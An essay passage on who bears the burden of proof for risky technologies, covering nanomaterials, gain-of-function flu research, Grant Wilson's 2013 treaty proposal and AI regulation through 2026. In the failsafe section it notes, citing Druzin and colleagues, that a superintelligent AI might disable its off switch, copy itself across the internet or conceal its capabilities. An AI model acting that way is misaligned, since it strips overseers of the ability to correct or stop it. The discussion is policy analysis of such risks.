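The ETC Group called in 2002 for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, and repeated the call in *The Big Down* in January 2003. It worried less about grey goo than about particles already entering products, because very small particles may get into living cells and behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. It wanted governments to set up an open international process to assess the effects on health, the environment and society. In 2003 it also asked laboratories to stop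 using synthetic nanoparticles until governments had adopted good practices for handling them. It did not say what results would allow production to resume.

No government agreed to this. But the British government had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the field, and in July 2004 they published *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies*. The two academies saw no case for a general moratorium, but they wanted to ban the deliberate release of free nanoparticles, for example to clean up polluted ground, until research had demonstrated that the potential benefits outweighed the potential risks. Free nanoparticles are those not fixed inside another material, such as a plastic panel.

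For one kind of use, the academies placed the burden of proof on the proponent, who had to show that the benefits outweighed the risks rather than prove harmlessness. They were stricter about consumer products, and wanted a scientific committee to fully assess the safety of nanoparticles before a manufacturer could add them as an ingredient. Both conditions are much easier to satisfy than the ETC Group's, because a company can tell what evidence it has to produce.

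They could only make recommendations, though. The British government first asked companies to volunteer data on their nanomaterials, and received only about a dozen submissions in two years. Since 2013, the European Union has required companies to send safety data to the European Commission six months before selling most cosmetics that contain nanomaterials. Companies supplied much evidence only when a law made sales depend on it, and only for some products.

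### Engineered viruses

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn whether the virus could cause a human pandemic. This is gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful.

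In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories disclosed a series of accidents with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu. That July, scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group asked for experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens to stop until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of their risks and benefits and a comparison with safer ways of getting the same knowledge. Another group, Scientists for Science, answered within weeks that laboratories could do such work safely and that it was essential for understanding disease. They added that the benefits of research are often unexpected and therefore hard to weigh against the risks in advance, which is true, but equally true of research that carries no risk of a pandemic.

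The two sides' estimates of the danger were far apart. Writing in the journal *mBio* in December 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used the record of American high-containment laboratories to estimate a chance of about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year that a worker would become infected. They multiplied this by a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread around the world. For each year that one laboratory did the work, this gave a roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic and between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. Fouchier replied in the same journal that an infection in his laboratory would spread to other people about once in 33 billion years.

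Lipsitch and Inglesby had averaged over many laboratories, some of which took fewer precautions than Fouchier's and worked with other organisms. Fouchier started with the risk at his own laboratory, then lowered the estimate for each safeguard, including sealed cabinets, vaccinated staff and quarantine. Multiplying these reductions is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and a worker who hides a mistake may defeat several at once.

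The formula for flawed arguments is more useful for viruses than it was for colliders, because the chance of disaster given a flaw can be estimated from the record of laboratory infections. For colliders, that chance was a guess. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's reasoning is flawed, and that if it is, the lower estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year is right. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10 million a year, over 3,000 times his figure.

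In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for research that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. It asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. Work on natural strains could continue unless it was likely to have the same effect, and agency heads could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause initially covered 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted 10 of them.

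The government ended the pause in December 2017, after commissioning a long study of the risks and benefits. Under the new rules, a panel reviewed such projects before they received funding. Applicants had to convince the panel that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would work as well, so the burden of proof stayed with the researchers. But the panel belonged to the department that funded the research. This was similar to the arrangement for the colliders.

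On 5 May 2025, the day before a stricter policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. He also cut off federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until a safer and more enforceable policy was in place, Axios reported in *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). The White House missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the policy for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. Researchers could do nothing to end the pause, because only the government could write the policy it depended on.

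The new policy appeared on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. It bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires independent reviews of some other risky projects, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a list of pathogens, whereas officials must now consider the possible consequences of the research. That makes it harder to escape review by choosing an unlisted organism, but it gives officials more to decide. For the banned category, the US government has moved from pausing research until there was better evidence towards relinquishment, at least with public money.

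### Why the funder could stop the work

A funding agency can refuse a research grant without proving that the experiment is dangerous, because nobody is entitled to a grant and applicants already have to make the case for one. Wagner had to persuade judges that they had the power to intervene, and the ETC Group had to persuade governments to restrict companies that were spending their own money. The American government only had to stop paying, and it had a list of the projects it funded, so it knew whom to contact.

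CERN also depended on public funds, so control of the money can't fully explain the difference. Its European member states could have withheld money until an outside panel had reviewed the LHC. They had little reason to, because hardly any physicists were worried, and Kapusta knew of none who truly feared a disaster. In 2014, by contrast, well-known epidemiologists and microbiologists were asking for the pause, and there had just been accidents at the government's own laboratories.

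A funder can also restrict only the work it pays for. The 2014 pause did not bind companies or foreign laboratories that paid for their own experiments, and the 2026 ban covers only federal support. Stopping that other work would require a law or, if it is done abroad, an agreement between countries.

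## How did Grant Wilson's 2013 treaty plan place the burden, and where does AI policy place it now?

In 2013 Wilson was an associate of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research organisation, which announced that the *Virginia Environmental Law Journal* had accepted his paper. He proposed one treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, partly because he expected the three fields to merge. He wanted an agreement between countries because a national rule leaves everyone abroad free to carry on. He gave the example of Richard Seed, an American physicist who threatened to clone a human in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. Wilson thought only bioengineering posed an immediate danger of global catastrophe, but he wanted the treaty in place before nanotechnology and AI posed one too.

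### A binding duty

Several treaties already contained precautionary wording, and Wilson judged each by what it obliged governments to do. The 1992 climate convention repeats the Rio Declaration's rule that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Wilson called this wording negative, because a government that does nothing for some other reason, such as cost, still complies. The word "should" in the convention also makes the rule non-binding. A World Trade Organization agreement on food safety and plant and animal health lets members restrict imports when the evidence is insufficient. This permission is only an exception to the trade rules, so each country chooses its own level of protection. That may be tolerable for food, but an engineered virus that escaped in the least careful country would threaten all the others.

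Wilson's model was the convention on trade in endangered species, whose members "shall, in the case of uncertainty" act in the best interest of conserving the species. The convention sets out specific steps for meeting this duty. For example, before governments can stop protecting a species on the most endangered list, they must move it to a less strict list and monitor it there. Wilson wanted a similar duty for dangerous technologies, binding on every member state.

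### Concern first, then rebuttal

Wilson's treaty could place the burden of proof on a technology's proponents only after an international body of experts found "reasonable grounds for concern", the European Commission's phrase, that a risk exceeded the acceptable level. He included this step because he doubted that governments would regulate entirely speculative risks. He gave the example of swarms of tiny robots that search for oil underground. If the experts found such grounds, every member state would have to restrict the robots, or even prohibit them until there was more research. The treaty could then require the proponents to rebut the concern before they continued.

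For the plastic-eating microbe, the experts could cite the possible 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The company could not rebut this while the evidence was inconclusive, so the release would stop in every member state. But someone who imagined a catastrophe without supporting data could not stop anything. Wilson's plan therefore avoids much of Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids every option.

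The plan is weaker on the standard of proof, because Wilson did not say what level of risk was acceptable. He left that to the experts who would judge the evidence, so a company would not know how good its evidence had to be until they had set a level. The experts would include representatives of civil society and would have to consider public comments. Wilson modelled their powers on those of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which writes and enforces regulations. They could require permits, ban technologies and punish violations that had done no harm, though the member states could vote to overrule them.

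Wilson also wanted special courts. American federal judges often ask whether expert evidence is testable and whether scientists generally accept it. Claims about global catastrophes have trouble meeting these standards, because nobody can safely test a catastrophe and few scientists expect an improbable one. He suggested either national "science courts", which would have to consider minority scientific opinions, or an international court open to ordinary citizens. For activities chosen by the expert body, the proponent would have to establish "the lack of an unacceptable risk" to win. Walter Wagner, who lost his collider case because his fears were speculative, would have had a better chance in such a court. People with much weaker arguments would too, so the judges would need enough scientific knowledge to distinguish strong arguments from weak ones.

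### When nobody can estimate the risk

A rebuttal is possible only if research can reveal how large the risk is. For cases where research cannot, Wilson offered two policies without choosing between them. Under the first, which he took from Sunstein, the experts would identify steps against an extremely bad worst case, however unlikely. States would have to take these steps if they cost little and did not divert money from other crucial investments. For AI, states might require "an approved failsafe mechanism" in every superintelligent system with direct or indirect control over weapons. Under the second policy, states would ban or restrict the work until scientists had proved that the risk could be brought below the level of a global catastrophe. States might, for example, bar laboratories from making certain deadly viruses until experts had proved that a vaccine would prevent deaths on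 a global scale.

Under the modest-cost policy, a developer installs the failsafe and carries on, and nobody has to show that the system is safe. If an AI in control of weapons has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone, and the failsafe would prevent this nine times out of ten, the remaining chance is 1 in 1,000, or 8 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. The failsafe would be well worth its cost, but the system would still be far too dangerous to use. Under the ban, the developer would have to wait for better evidence.

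Approving a failsafe would also be difficult. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that a superintelligent AI might disable its off switch, copy itself across the internet or conceal what it could do. If it ran power grids or the financial system, switching it off might cause enormous damage. An examiner could test the failsafe on a weaker system but would not know whether it would work on a stronger one.

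Lawmakers have since proposed measures similar to Wilson's failsafe, though the similarity doesn't show that the sponsors had read him. California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from training a powerful model unless they could shut it down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

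### Who would join, and who would check?

In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) looked for an organisation that could produce the treaty. Only countries and certain UN bodies could put it on the General Assembly's agenda. The World Health Organization had produced just one treaty, on tobacco, and the OECD, a group of developed countries, had only 34 members. Wilson and Baum thought a new international body might be best, but warned of "treaty fatigue" among governments that lacked the money or the desire for more obligations. Overcoming this fatigue might take relentless campaigning, an imminent threat or an actual catastrophe, which the treaty would then come too late to prevent.

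The legal scholar Craig Lerner doubted that enough countries would ever join. In *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018), he argued that countries weigh the risks and benefits of AI differently, and that those with the most to gain will not surrender control. He added that individuals or small groups could do AI research cheaply and "under the radar", so inspectors would need intrusive powers to find it.

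Lerner's argument about incentives is strong. Wilson warned that a treaty with gaps might leave "rogue states" with a monopoly on dangerous technologies, and he had no way to make them join. The argument about detection is weaker for the most capable AI models, because companies now train them in data centres that cost billions of dollars. The writer Gwern Branwen had noted that advanced chips come from a few expensive factories, which governments could regulate. But copying a finished model costs very little, so inspectors could detect the training of a new model much more easily than the use of a stolen one.

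Lerner would have opposed such a treaty even if every country had joined. He thinks global institutions encourage groupthink, and he recalls how few analysts foresaw the collapse of the Soviet Union. Separate countries try more solutions, provide backups for one another and answer to their own voters. This is a good reason to have many countries working on defences, but not to let each of them approve dangerous experiments. If ten countries independently assess a project that would kill everyone, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one approves it is about 40 per cent. A world body with a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving it would still be safer.

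### Regulation or relinquishment?

In December 2014, the AI researchers Sotala and Yampolskiy published *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people across a wide range of tasks. They described Wilson's plan as possibly the most detailed proposal for regulating AGI so far. They generally supported regulation because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, but they did not know which form of regulation would work best. They rejected relinquishment, including Joy's version, because no society had permanently given up a technology with so many uses.

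Their survey also covers two problems that affect Wilson's plan. Nobody has found a clear line between AGI and ordinary AI, so his experts might not know which projects to examine. Governments also might not act until a spectacular achievement, an "AGI Sputnik", convinced them that AGI was possible, and developers might then build it before diplomats finished negotiating. This second problem is a good reason to agree on the procedure early, as Wilson wanted, even if the experts have nothing to restrict for years.

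Sotala and Yampolskiy expected little regulation in the near future, because most academics did not consider AGI a serious threat. Within ten years, many prominent AI researchers considered it one.

### From a pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write safety protocols that would make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. They borrowed this standard from criminal law, where it is the strictest standard of proof, but did not make the end of the pause depend on meeting it. The laboratories did not pause, as Druzin and colleagues note.

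The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, goes much further. Its signatories want governments to prohibit developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could do the work safely and stay in control, and the public strongly supported the work. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

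This prohibition comes close to Joy's relinquishment, but it can be lifted. It applies to any attempt to develop superintelligence, so nobody has to show reasonable grounds for concern about a particular project. The standard for lifting it is very high, since a sizeable minority of sceptical scientists could keep it in force, and the statement names no body to decide when a scientific consensus exists. Because the prohibition covers development as well as release, evidence of safety would have to come from theory and weaker systems. The statement also requires public support, so a company with a perfect proof of safety would still have to persuade the public. This partly meets Martin Rees's objection that nobody had asked the rest of the world about the collider.

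### A duty under existing law?

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a duty to act on the threat from AI, even without a new treaty. In their view, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so governments may not use scientific disagreement about the threat as an excuse for doing nothing. They add that the right to life obliges states to protect people from the threat.

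Druzin and colleagues also think it logical for AI developers to bear the burden of proof. They cite Judge Weeramantry, who wrote in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests that the party causing a danger may hold most of the information about it. A 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic contained a rule of this kind. States that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that the dumping would do no harm. Druzin and colleagues would keep AI products off the market until their potential adverse effects, including any existential threat, "are fully understood".

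Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing the burden does not yet have enough international support. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not necessarily reverse the burden of proof. On the weaker reading of the precautionary principle that Druzin and colleagues describe, governments may restrict a technology but are not required to. This reading would put no duty on developers, but it would help a government whose AI restrictions were challenged under trade law, because World Trade Organization judges have accepted that a country may rely in good faith on qualified scientists who hold a minority view.

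Weeramantry's argument fits AI well, since the companies control their models and much of the evidence about them. It supports requiring companies to disclose and test, but not requiring them to fully understand their models. No developer can meet that standard at present, so it would amount to a ban. Market entry is also a late point at which to impose the burden, because a system that escaped during training or internal use could cause a disaster without ever going on sale.

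Critics such as the legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, object to the whole approach. McGinnis argues that the benefits of AI are certain while experts disagree about the existential risk, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that waiting for proof may be fatal, and that even Sunstein accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. McGinnis's advice is reasonable only if regulators will learn enough before the danger arrives, and he cannot know that any better than the people he criticises.

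### Permission to train and release

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants new legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published in November, he argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, not only on whether they do. Companies developing the most advanced models would have to assess the risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

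This plan would require companies to produce evidence, but that alone would not give them the burden of proof. If the government had to find a training run dangerous before blocking it, the run would go ahead whenever the evidence was inconclusive, as it would have under Richard Posner's proposed review board. Under licensing, the company would need an authority's approval before starting, so the run would not go ahead on inconclusive evidence.

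*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was shaping regulation for its own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford compulsory testing more easily than new competitors can. Applying the rules only to the most advanced models would spare small companies at first, but they would face the costs just as they became serious rivals. Still, Anthropic's motives are not evidence of whether its models are safe. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of capture by having people with no stake in any AI company write the tests.

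In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A day after that report, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

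The Trump administration had nevertheless begun to control releases, as Lawfare describes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

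A developer that in practice needs the government's consent bears much of the burden of proof, whatever the order calls the arrangement. But in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Companies can hardly plan their safety research around a standard that may change without notice, and outsiders cannot check whether officials are applying it fairly. The experts in Wilson's plan, by contrast, would normally have consulted the public before major decisions.

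On 3 December the White House announced that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that.

### Back to court

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They are using California's laws against unfair business practices to try to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

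The plaintiffs would normally have to prove their case, whereas Wilson's special court could have required the companies to prove theirs. But the plaintiffs have two advantages over Wagner. They are suing American companies that control the work, whereas the American government did not control CERN. They also cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity, and CERN's physicists had given no such warning about their machine. These warnings will make it harder for the companies to dismiss the danger as speculative, although a warning that AI in general might be catastrophic does not show that any particular model is.

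### Influence and resemblance

Few of these proposals have a documented link to Joy or Wilson. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite both of them. Lerner cites Joy and Kurzweil's 2005 article on the influenza genome to attack their faith in international agreements. The AI Safety Newsletter traces the Statement on Superintelligence to earlier open letters about AI, including one from 2023 on the risk of extinction.

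Druzin and colleagues' proposal most closely resembles Wilson's. This may be because both start from the precautionary principle in environmental treaties and from Sunstein's work on catastrophic risk, so Druzin and colleagues could have arrived at similar rules without having read Wilson. However, they rely on the Rio Declaration's wording, and Wilson thought such wording too weak.
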